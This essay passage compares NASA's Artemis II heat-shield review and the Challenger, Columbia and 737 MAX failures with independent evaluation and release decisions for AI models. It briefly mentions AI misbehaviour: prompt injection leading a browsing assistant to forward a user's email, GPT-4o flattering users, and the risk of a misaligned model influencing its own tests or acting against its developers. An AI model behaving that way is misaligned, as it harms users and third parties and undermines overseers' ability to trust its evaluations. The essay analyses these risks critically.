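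Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that NASA redacted almost all of the team's final report, so the public can't check what the team wrote. NASA may have had a legitimate reason. It treated the technical documents as subject to US arms-export rules, and capsule heat shields have a lot in common with those on warheads. But those rules are a poor reason to hide whether the reviewers disagreed or which questions they left open.

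### Camarda's complaints about the team

Camarda says that NASA filled the team with "friends of the program", including employees and former employees. He says nobody on it could run independent tests or analysis, NASA provided no money for them, and the members had little or no access to dissenting views. By his account, Hill told the team early on that everyone would have to agree with the written report and that it would contain no dissenting opinions. One member first said he would not fly on Artemis II but later changed his mind, which Camarda attributes to hearing only one side.

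He adds that NASA rejected his offer to assemble an outside team in June 2023, and that it kept Dan Rasky, the heat-shield specialist, off every team working on the problem.

The complaint about membership is partly true, since Hill had spent much of his career at NASA and sat on its safety advisory panel. But few people know enough about heat shields to review this one, and many of them have worked for NASA. Camarda himself was there for 45 years. The lack of independent tests is more serious. According to NASA's account, the team assessed the evidence that the investigation had gathered, and the account mentions no tests by the team itself. Such a team can catch a bad inference, but it will probably miss a problem that the original tests left out, and the tests before Artemis I had left one out.

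The rule against dissent would be the most damaging if Camarda is right about it. But he was not on the team and does not say who told him. A chair may also push for agreement to make people argue until they settle their differences. Readers need to know whether a member who was still unconvinced at the end could have said so in print.

Hill said that the critics lacked information, and he also vouched for how NASA prepared the flight. He attended one of the formal reviews before launch and told Stahl that it reminded him of NASA at its best.

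### The safety advisory panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, advises NASA and Congress. In February 2024 it named the charring of the heat shield as one of two Artemis II issues it was watching especially closely, according to Carreau, in *NASA Safety Panel IDs Two Issues In Moon To Mars Artemis Mission*. But when NASA announced its decision that December, the panel had not yet reviewed the engineering or the risk assessments, and planned to do so early in 2025. Its members don't normally do detailed technical analysis in any case.

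SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that by February 2026 the panel had "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks" on Artemis II. In the same annual report, the panel called Artemis III, then planned as the first landing, high risk, and said that NASA probably could not have the landing craft ready within the next few years. Since the panel was willing to say that about the agency's most important mission, its confidence in Artemis II was probably sincere. But that confidence was in how NASA manages risks, which is less specific than a judgement that the Avcoat would hold. The panel was also assessing work that one of its own members, Hill, had already endorsed, although both NASA and the panel said he had chaired the review in a separate capacity.

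The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and Camarda give different accounts of how free NASA's staff were to object. The panel called open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" and had heard no evidence of any, though it warned that subtler habits can also make an organisation unsafe. Camarda says that employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the programme in public, and points out that Rasky spoke on television only after he retired at the end of 2025. The accounts could both be true, because a panel would find no retaliation if people were too afraid to speak.

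### The January 2026 meeting

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator a year after the agency chose the new path. On 8 January 2026 he held a three-hour meeting at headquarters about that decision. He later told a television station that he wanted to gauge dissenting opinions. NASA invited two journalists but kept most of the discussion off the record because it involved confidential information. It refused CNN's request to attend.

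In Camarda's account, Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Camarda was not allowed to present his case, and neither Hill's team nor the NASA Engineering and Safety Center could present its findings. Nobody showed him the new reentry path. He put many of his technical objections into the paper he wrote afterwards.

The meeting ended Olivas's doubts but left Camarda more worried. Isaacman told the station that the meeting had "only reaffirmed my confidence" in NASA's engineers. Stahl wrote in April that two concerned former astronauts had met Hill's team and the engineers in January and then appeared to accept the decision. If Camarda was one of them, Stahl's account was wrong about him.

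Isaacman did more for a public critic than he had to, and the engineers' presentation changed an informed sceptic's mind, so the meeting was not just for show. But if the decision was already final, nothing Camarda said could have stopped the flight, so the meeting was not a review. Camarda would have been more useful in the autumn of 2024, when NASA was still testing its options. Edgar Zapata, a retired engineer from Kennedy Space Center, told Wattles that once the agency decides to do something, it tends to find a way to move forward.

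NASA held the authority to say no throughout, while Hill's team and the safety panel could only advise. An official said in October 2024 that the administrator would make the final decision about the shield. The launch later required the agreement of mission managers, who gave it unanimously.

### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Suppose that, before any review, there is an 80% chance that the engineers are right. A reviewer will approve a correct conclusion 95% of the time. If the reviewer depends on the engineers for data and explanations, suppose that he or she will also approve a wrong conclusion 60% of the time. After an approval, the chance that the engineers are right is

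(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

If a more independent reviewer would approve a wrong conclusion only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how independence makes an approval more informative without affecting whether the conclusion is true.

The evidence that Hill's team was independent is mixed. Hill was initially sceptical, and the team included experts from outside NASA. But the programme had a role in appointing the team, the team apparently ran no tests of its own, and a rule allegedly prohibited dissent. If that rule existed, we can learn little from the number of people who signed the report, because they would all have had to sign the same text.

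The evidence that NASA was right about the cause comes from the permeable patches and the arc-jet tests, not from the review. It would be just as strong if Orion's own managers had been the whole review team. Likewise, the pieces that apparently broke off too early for NASA's theory would still count against it if the team had been entirely independent. Camarda's complaints about the review, even if all of them are true, are reasons to give its approval less weight, not evidence that the shield would fail.

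### Outside assessors at AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found some ways to make a partly secret review more useful to the public. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its argument, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They try to tell readers wherever a conclusion depends on evidence that the public can't see. METR (2026) published both the original review and the updated one, and explained how they differ.

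METR also ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Hill's team could have published a similar statement without revealing anything about Avcoat.

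In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what the six publish. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which develops tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

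Delays matter more for AI models than for spacecraft because companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 in November, soon after GPT-6 Astra. If it had asked assessors to hold back a report on GPT-6 Astra for two months, many readers would have moved on to the newer model before the report came out.

| Reviewer | Who brought it in | Who controls what the public reads | Can it stop the flight or release? |
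|---|---|---|---|
| Hill's team | The Moon to Mars programme | NASA, which redacted most of the report | No |
| NASA's safety advisory panel | Congress | The panel | No |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, apart from narrow redactions | No |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | OpenAI | The assessors, apart from redactions and possible delays | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for Waymo | The state | The department | Yes |

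Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publication can still influence customers, lawmakers and the company's own staff if the report appears in time and somebody acts on it. OpenAI says the outside tests it arranges before releases supplement the evaluations under its own safety policy, so OpenAI still judges whether the results are good enough.

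Unlike Hill's team, these assessors can test the system themselves, which is a clear advantage. But they share one of the team's weaknesses, because the organisation under review chose them, and a company that dislikes a harsh report can look for a gentler assessor next time. This kind of arrangement has also not yet been tested in the hardest case, when the assessors think a release is dangerous and the company has a lot of money at stake.

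### Two resignations

Staff can examine a company's decisions from the inside, and some have left in protest. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

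Hubinger usefully distinguishes between today's model and future ones, since a developer can be right that today's model is safe enough to release and still be on course to build one that isn't. Coxon's warning was mostly about where the companies are heading, so it is weak evidence against any particular release.

David Robinson's departure is more directly relevant to releases because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, where outsiders learn about a model's known failures. Robinson had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

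An outsider can check little of what either side said in that exchange. Giving up a good job is a sacrifice, so both resignations are evidence that Coxon and Robinson meant what they said. But they don't show that a test was faulty or that a company got a failure rate wrong. Camarda at least pointed to particular figures in NASA's files.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies. If many do, the companies will lose the people most likely to object before a bad release, as well as some of their credibility. That would make outside assessors more important.

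### How the crew accepted the risk

The Artemis II crew had 16 months between NASA's decision and their launch, and they used the time to question the engineers. The commander, Reid Wiseman, told reporters that anyone about to board the rocket would have felt just as comfortable after sitting in the same meetings and going through the same data. Victor Glover, the pilot, told Spaceflight Now that the critics had not been in those meetings from the beginning. But he didn't want to dismiss their criticism, and he credited their prodding with making NASA more careful.

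Glover's confidence came partly from looking the engineers in the eye and shaking their hands. Meeting people is a natural way to decide whether to trust them, but it is weak evidence about a heat shield, because sincere engineers can be wrong. The crew's acceptance adds little to the technical case for flying, because they relied largely on the work that Camarda was disputing.

The astronauts' consent was about as good as anyone could ask for. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't have to repeat the surgeon's research, but does have to know the main dangers, including any serious disagreement among doctors, and be free to decline. The astronauts knew about the damage to the first shield and about the critics, and they could have refused to fly. Refusing would have meant giving up a trip around the Moon, which is a great loss but not coercion. A refusal might not have stopped the mission,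 because NASA could have offered the seat to somebody else.

Users of an AI system usually know much less. An ordinary user is likely to see a short notice that the system can make mistakes, rather than the system card. The notice doesn't mention that the model guesses more often about obscure facts, or that a web page might contain instructions aimed at a browsing assistant. People who used GPT-4o during the weekend in April 2025 when it flattered users could not have agreed to that risk, because OpenAI had not recognised it.

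Some people have no choice about accepting the risk. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the passengers had chosen to ride in a driverless taxi, but the people working behind the cones had not agreed to be near one. If an attacker tricks a browsing assistant into forwarding its user's email, the messages may include private ones from friends who have never used the assistant. Artemis II put hardly anyone at risk except its four astronauts, who could have declined to fly. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, future AI systems could endanger everyone alive, and nobody could opt out.

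### When regulation can stand in for consent

Philosophers of technology describe releasing something before anyone has much experience with it as a social experiment. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* that engineering projects are experiments on the people they affect, and that engineers therefore need those people's informed consent. Ibo van de Poel (2016) developed the idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, which calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of its use to judge its risks and benefits reliably. Releasing such a technology is partly a way of finding out what it does.

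Van de Poel adapts the principles of medical research ethics into 16 conditions for experimenting responsibly with technology. Among other things, the operator should contain the risks, increase the scale gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. The people exposed should be informed, have some influence over the experiment, and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

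Nolla's acne pilot in Utah does fairly well by these standards, since it started small and patients can see a doctor instead. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the model from being used. A browsing assistant falls short for the user's friends, who aren't told about the risk and can't opt out of it.

One objection to requiring individual consent is that no society could run on it. A pedestrian never agrees to the risk from each passing car, and if one person's refusal could stop a technology, there would be no cars, power stations or aeroplanes. Van de Poel accepts much of this and asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body instead of everyone's consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a related answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), where he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social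 system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The pedestrian puts up with the risk from other people's cars and in return gets ambulances, deliveries and the right to drive.

This is a good reply where the system really exists. Utah set the terms of Nolla's pilot, and California was able to bar Waymo from its freeways. If Waymo's cars do cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, other people on city streets benefit even if they never ride in one.

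It works less well for general-purpose AI models, because in most places no public body has to approve them. The EU comes closest. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only once it is on the market. Elsewhere, the company that stands to profit from the release usually weighs the public's benefit against the public's risk by itself. The benefits also don't always reach the people at risk. Somebody whose private letter leaks through a friend's browsing assistant has gained nothing from the assistant, and is unlikely to be compensated because they may never find out how the letter got out.

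## What the safe return of Artemis II shows, and what earlier accidents show

NASA recovered the heat shield and could compare the damage with its engineers' predictions. That comparison is much better evidence for their explanation of the char loss than the crew's survival is. The space shuttle and Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how easily an organisation can draw the wrong conclusion from flights that ended well.

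### What the inspectors found

Navy divers photographed the shield in the water soon after Orion landed. Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2's Heat Shield Hold Up?* explains that a discoloured patch in an early picture was a compression pad, one of the places where the capsule rests on the module behind it, and that it had behaved as engineers expected. Some people had thought the patch was abnormal damage because it looked like a missing chunk. The astronauts also bent down to look at the shield, and Wiseman says in *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* that they saw a little char loss on the shoulder, where the shield meets the cone of the capsule, but that the bottom looked wonderful.

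In its first assessment that April, NASA (2026) reported that the char loss was much smaller in quantity and size than on Artemis I, and consistent with the arc-jet tests. In October, after more analysis, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. The count of nine damaged places, against 103 on Artemis I, covers the dish, the large curved face of the shield, so it apparently excludes the loss on the shoulder. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA put both cracking and char loss at one-tenth of the Artemis I level.

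Some of the holes on Artemis I were more than an inch deep, according to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), which covers a meeting of NASA's safety panel. Depth matters most to the structure underneath, but NASA's April assessment gives no depths for the Artemis II holes. At the same meeting, Paul Hill, who had led the review that endorsed the new path, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", though the count of holes doesn't depend on his opinion.

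There is less public evidence about the separation bolts. Marín reports that the wear around them did not recur, but NASA's April assessment says only that inspectors found nothing unusual in the thermal protection system. NASA had also modified the bolts and added insulation, so even if the bolts were undamaged, that would not show that the new path protected them.

Orion entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed and landed 2.9 miles from its target. NASA had expected the new path to make the landing less precise, but the loss of precision was evidently small.

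Since August, engineers at Marshall have been cutting samples from the shield and X-raying its interior. They are also comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to see how much Avcoat wore away. NASA has aerial pictures of the descent, which should help show when the pieces came off.

### Which predictions the damage supports

NASA's engineers correctly predicted less damage than on Artemis I. Hu had said that the shield might lose some char, though not on the scale of Artemis I. Berger (2026), in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, reported from the January meeting that NASA's models and arc-jet tests pointed to significantly less cracking. Both predictions were public before the flight, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the result. But they didn't specify how much less damage to expect, so they would also have been right if the shield had come back with 60 damaged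 places.

Camarda did worse, since he had written that changing the path would do little. Berger's description of the two paths suggests where Camarda went wrong. Orion was heated for about 8 minutes on the new path, compared with 14 on the old one. Heating was similar on both paths for the first two and a half minutes, then somewhat stronger on the new path for the next couple of minutes.

Camarda reads NASA's chart as showing that 40 to 45 per cent of the larger pieces came off Artemis I in the first four minutes. If most of those had come off in the first two and a half minutes, Artemis II should have lost a similar number, because its shield went through much the same heating during that time. It didn't, so most of the early losses on Artemis I probably happened in the next minute and a half, when its heating was weaker than on Artemis II's path. This inference fits NASA's explanation,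 but it assumes that Berger and Camarda count from the same moment. The early losses seem to be real, because Berger lists them among the questions that had kept Olivas uneasy.

Camarda had also warned that moisture in the Avcoat could freeze and thaw on the launch pad and deepen any cracks. He pointed out that Artemis II had already been through several such cycles, but the shield still did well. Moisture may contribute to char loss, but the amount this shield absorbed evidently can't cause much by itself.

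The flight did not test Camarda's criticism of the Crack Indicator Tool, because engineers can pick the better of two paths even with a crude tool. He was also right about the outcome, since he had told CNN that the crew would probably come home.

NASA's result would be more impressive if Artemis II's heat shield was less permeable than Artemis I's, as Camarda and Olivas both say. Fortune and The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* make the same claim but give no measurement. Camarda's and Olivas's accounts are better evidence because both had seen NASA's data, and they are unlikely to share a bias because they disagreed about the flight.

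The claim therefore looks sound, but it adds little to the result. If the permeable 6% of the first shield had been damaged at the same rate as the rest, that shield would have had about 110 damaged places (103 ÷ 0.94) instead of 103, which would make the contrast with nine only slightly greater.

### How little one safe flight proves

If all anyone knew about Artemis II was that its crew survived, a risk of death as high as 95% would still be plausible. That is the upper limit from the formula for a clean run of tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, when *n* = 1. Even at that risk, one crew in 20 would come home. Nobody thought the risk was anywhere near that high, and the ground tests and Artemis I had already given grounds to rule it out before Artemis II landed.

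A safe flight also does little to settle an argument between two estimates. Take somebody who thinks that a risk of 1 in 30 and a risk of 1 in 300 are equally likely to be right. The chance of a safe flight is 29/30 on the first estimate and 299/300 on the second. After a safe flight, the odds in favour of the higher risk change by a factor of

(29/30) ÷ (299/300) ≈ 0.97.

This person's confidence in the higher figure falls from 50% to about 49%.

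| Higher estimate of the risk | Lower estimate | Factor by which one safe flight changes the odds of the higher estimate | Safe flights in a row before the lower estimate is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 1 in 30 | 1 in 300 | 0.97 | 76 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 230 |

The last column assumes that both estimates start out equally likely. The top row uses the two ends of Ed Pope's range for the probability of a heat-shield failure on Artemis II, which he gave to Scientific American. Even at the pessimistic end of that range, the crew had an 80% chance of returning safely, so their return doesn't refute him.

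The bottom row uses two estimates for the space shuttle. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay that applies NASA's history to AI, reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The first 24 shuttle flights all returned safely. Someone who began undecided between the two estimates would have lowered the probability that the engineers were right only from 50% to 44% after those flights. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, which multiplied the odds in favour of the engineers' estimate over the managers' by 1,000. The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

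### Why the damage is better evidence

Almost any plausible estimate of the risk made a safe return likely, so the return could not do much to show which estimate was right. The number of damaged places on the heat shield was a better test of NASA's explanation of the cause. If NASA was right, the shield should have come back with far fewer than 100, but if the re-entry path made little difference, it should have come back with something like 100.

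All 186 Avcoat blocks in the shield went through the same reentry, so they don't count as 186 separate tests, even though nearly all of them passed. Similarly, testing 30 umbrellas in one light breeze doesn't show how any of them would do in a storm. The nine damaged places are good evidence about how damage varied across this shield, but weak evidence about how it would vary from one flight to the next.

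The strength of the comparison between the two flights depends on how much damage varies between flights on the same path. Suppose about two-thirds of flights on a given path have a damage count within a factor of two of the path's typical count. Between two flights on equally harmful paths, a drop as large as the one from 103 to nine would then happen by luck about once in 150. If the factor were five, it would happen about once in seven. Nobody has measured this variation, because NASA has flown each path only once with this kind of shield. But arc-jet tests on the ground showed the same difference between the paths, which makes luck a much less likely explanation.

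The temperature of the composite layer under the Avcoat can show how close the crew came to danger, which a damage count can't. Berger reports that on Artemis I this layer reached at most 160°F, against a limit of 500°F. That settles a question NASA's public account had left open, and it means Hu was right in 2023 when he said the shield had plenty of margin left. EconoTimes' summary of the October results gives Orion's outside and cabin temperatures but not the composite layer's, which would be the most useful number from Artemis II.

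The 160°F doesn't establish that the shield could have taken several times as much damage. NASA once inferred a similar margin for the space shuttle, and it was wrong.

### Challenger and the safety factor of three

Each of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters was built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On several flights, hot gas reached the rings and eroded them. In the worst case that engineers considered, the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, the seal had failed only when they cut a ring to a depth of one full radius, so they concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

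The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to this use of "safety factor." If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load a bridge was built to carry, the bridge has failed, rather than shown a safety factor of three, because the beam was not designed to crack. The O-rings were likewise not supposed to erode at all. Since NASA did not know what controlled the erosion, it had no reason to expect that the next ring would erode by only a third.

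NASA also had a formula for the erosion, but Feynman pointed out that some measurements were twice as high as its curve and others half as high. Camarda adds in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that the model left out how the joint moved under load, which opened a gap that the rings had to fill. He thinks the Crack Indicator Tool makes the same mistake by leaving out how a crack grows until a piece comes off. His comparison of the models is fair, but NASA used the Crack Indicator Tool to move Orion away from the conditions that had caused damage, whereas it launched Challenger in worse conditions than any shuttle had faced before.

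Those conditions included a launch temperature of 36°F, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch. The commission found that all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been only about 1 in 300. All 24 flights had landed safely, so the clear warning in the inspection records could not be seen from the outcomes alone. The people debating the launch the night before had looked mainly at the flights with damage, but the pattern is visible only when the undamaged flights are included.

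NASA calculated a safety margin for the O-ring erosion in the shuttle's boosters even though it had failed to explain the erosion. Review then failed too: engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching Challenger in the cold, and managers overruled them.

Feynman's objection applies to the 160°F measured on Artemis I. The Avcoat was not designed to come off in chunks, so the measurement shows only that the structure could withstand the particular holes left on that flight. By 2026, however, NASA had a tested explanation for the holes, which it never had for the eroded O-rings before the Challenger accident.

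### Columbia and a model outside its data

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and shuttle managers had come to see the damage mainly as a repair job between missions, although the original design rules did not allow any debris to hit the shuttle.

While Columbia's crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which had been calibrated with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. They estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated it at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. Camarda's paper says that NASA used Crater on foam more than 6,000 times the size of its test pieces, which is too high, at about ten times the engineers' ratio. His point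 still holds because even 400 times is far too large, but the error is a reason to check his other figures where possible.

Crater predicted that the foam might go right through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program had tended to overestimate damage in tests with small pieces. They had no good reason to think it would also do so for a piece hundreds of times larger. In any case, the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. Some engineers wanted pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers decided not to get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

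Both the margin calculation and the inspection failed here. People explained away a model's alarming result, and NASA then did not take its only chance to inspect. Engineers can assume that a model overestimates risk only in the range where someone has checked that it does.

Camarda flew on the next shuttle mission, and he says that NASA still trusted its calculations too much. Before that flight, the crew asked NASA to remove a large foam ramp from the fuel tank. By his account, NASA estimated the chance that the ramp would cause the loss of the crew at 1 in 10,000 and kept it, and during the launch foam from the ramp came off and narrowly missed a wing. The estimate was for a fatal accident, not for falling foam, so the near miss does not directly contradict it. But the estimate could be right only if foam was very unlikely to fall or rarely fatal when it did, and after Columbia neither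 was a safe assumption.

### The 737 MAX and the instructions to pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash, despite an alarming estimate of the risk. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for switching off the system that moved the tail. Boeing began work on new software.

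That December the FAA estimated that, if the design stayed unchanged, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every three years, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly to the emergency. The FAA regarded the instructions as enough protection until the software was ready. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a U.S. House committee released it.

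On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software pushed its nose down, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the system as instructed. They then couldn't move the tail far enough by hand at the speed they were flying, so they switched the system back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

The FAA's estimate was probably much too low. About 300 of the eventual 4,800 aircraft were in service between the two crashes. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the whole fleet and about 45 years, the chance of another within 19 weeks was less than 1%.

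The remedy for the MAX failed because it depended on pilots doing something difficult within seconds while several alarms were going off. Orion's new path did not depend on anyone reacting correctly during the descent. The acceptance of the MAX's risk was also inadequate, because the FAA accepted it on behalf of passengers who did not know that the regulator expected more crashes. Wiseman's crew, by contrast, had spent over a year questioning the engineers. The MAX made many thousands of safe flights between the two accidents, and anyone judging it by those flights would have thought the problem was under control.

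### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and coined the phrase *normalization of deviance* for the way NASA came to accept the damaged O-rings. Engineers look into a departure from the design and find a reason to think it is tolerable. The next flight goes well, which seems to confirm their judgement, and that damage becomes the new normal. When somewhat worse damage turns up, they compare it with the last flight rather than the original design, so the difference looks small.

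Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed the agency's procedures, held the required reviews and recorded the O-ring erosion as they were supposed to, though people often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" to mean that somebody broke the safety rules. Each decision looked reasonable to those who made it, so looking for rule-breakers would not have exposed the problem.

The Space Review's essay applies the idea to Artemis II by comparing NASA to airline pilots who habitually touch down too far along the runway. Nearly all of these landings end without trouble because runways are long, until a pilot does the same thing on a short runway in bad weather. The essay argues that NASA needed a solution for the heat shield and chose to live with the fault, and that after accepting such a risk "it is impossible to know when it is too much".

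Some evidence supports this view. Hu spoke of leftover margin in March 2023, when nobody knew why the char had come off. Berger reports that officials at the January meeting acknowledged that the 2019 arc-jet test had given hints of the char loss, but said the hints were unclear and had caused no great alarm at the time. The early O-ring erosion was also an unclear sign that caused no great alarm at the time.

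NASA's response to Artemis I fits the pattern less well. It did not fly again until it had an explanation for the heat-shield damage, and it gave up half of its launch opportunities to avoid the harmful conditions. Berger reports that its leaders considered a crewed flight in low Earth orbit, a second flight around the Moon without a crew, and using the capsule intended for Artemis III, which had permeable Avcoat. Kshatriya told him that swapping the capsules would have required too many modifications, partly because only the later one could dock with another spacecraft. NASA's leaders would have had no reason to consider such alternatives if they had thought the damage was normal.

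NASA also tested what would happen if its explanation was wrong. Its engineers exposed the composite base, without any Avcoat, to intense heat for between ten seconds and ten minutes. They concluded that even if large sections of the shield failed, the capsule would stay solid and watertight and the crew would survive. Camarda dismissed this "torch test" as a desperate last attempt. It was considerably stronger than his account suggested, because the longest exposure exceeded the eight minutes of heating that the capsule would go through. Berger does not say whether the longest exposures were also the hottest. Still, NASA assumed far worse damage than it had seen, rather than inferring safety from how little it had seen, as it had with the O-rings.

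One flight is also too few to show what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, which needs a series of decisions that each start from the last. Artemis II could still become the first step. NASA plans to fly Artemis III in 2027 with more uniform blocks and more consistent permeability, and Hill expects it to return without char loss. If that shield comes back with nine holes, NASA will have to treat them as unexpected and find the cause. Normalization will have begun if managers instead accept the holes because Artemis II had the same number.

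Camarda told Wattles his greatest fear was that a safe flight would persuade NASA's leaders that they make decisions well. This worried him more than losing the crew. Olivas thought the flight was justified but agreed about the danger, saying of good luck that "sometimes we trade that for being good". At least one decision suggests that NASA can avoid this mistake. In February 2026 it classified Starliner's 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although both astronauts got home unharmed.

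### Rehberger's warning about AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection. Rehberger argues that AI companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it isn't, particularly when an attacker is involved. They let models take important actions based on text that nobody has checked. In his view, because nothing usually goes wrong, the companies mistake the lack of a successful attack for security, and over time they become less careful or drop human oversight.

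The argument is strong where attackers are concerned. Reading ten million harmless web pages doesn't test whether an assistant can resist an attack. Its clean record may just mean that criminals haven't yet found it worth attacking, and that could change within a week. Willison worries that nobody will care about the problem until there is a spectacular theft.

A good record is better evidence about accidental failures. Orion had flown only once on the new path, but developers can watch a model answer millions of ordinary requests. If it almost never makes a certain kind of error, they have good grounds to worry less about that error, as long as they can recognise it and people keep using the model in the same way. Relaxing a safeguard can be a result of learning rather than normalization of deviance.

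Writing openly about a problem doesn't protect an organisation from getting used to it. NASA had many records of O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident and still came to accept it. This answers another objection, that the AI companies have not stopped noticing the hazard. OpenAI's head of security, for example, called prompt injection unsolved the day after the company launched its browser.

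*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* argues more broadly that every AI release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve without adequate tests. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation software, and said it was monitoring the risk that a misaligned model could influence its tests. According to the essay, Anthropic had also promised to define its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third, but the fourth was still undefined in April 2026, almost a year after Claude Opus 4 reached the third.

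The missed promise is the better evidence, because the company departed from a standard it had set itself. But the essay doesn't show that Anthropic relaxed because earlier releases had gone well. Competition could also explain the missed promise, and the essay attributes the pace of releases to competition. Showing normalization would require cases in which a company accepted a worse result and gave the previous model's safe record as its reason. Anthropic also raised its estimate of alignment risk in September 2026 after several incidents, which is evidence against normalization.

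Pike, who also compares AI with the shuttle, points out that AI has not yet had a disaster on the scale of Challenger, and looks to older technology for the likely forms of one. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Its manufacturer had replaced hardware fail-safes with software. An earlier machine had some of the same programming faults, but its hardware kept them from hurting anyone, so its good record was not evidence that the software was safe. A company that stops asking users to confirm an assistant's actions because the assistant has caused no harm so far could be making the same mistake if users had been catching its errors.

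A developer can make this kind of mistake less likely by writing down, before a release, how often it expects each known failure and what rate would make it restrict or withdraw the model. It then has to compare the new results with those figures, rather than quietly accepting any failure rate that caused no serious harm in the last model.

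## Working through three AI release decisions

A developer that has written down how often it expects a known failure still has to decide whether to release the system. NASA's five steps, adapted for software, give it seven questions to answer first:

1. Can the developer reproduce the failure?
2. Does it know the cause well enough to say where the failure will not occur?
3. Can it keep people's use of the system within those conditions?
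4. Has it checked its estimate of the failure rate on data that it did not use to build the estimate?
5. What happens if the estimate is wrong?
6. Can it stop the use in time to prevent serious harm?
7. Have the people at risk agreed, or has someone accountable decided for them?

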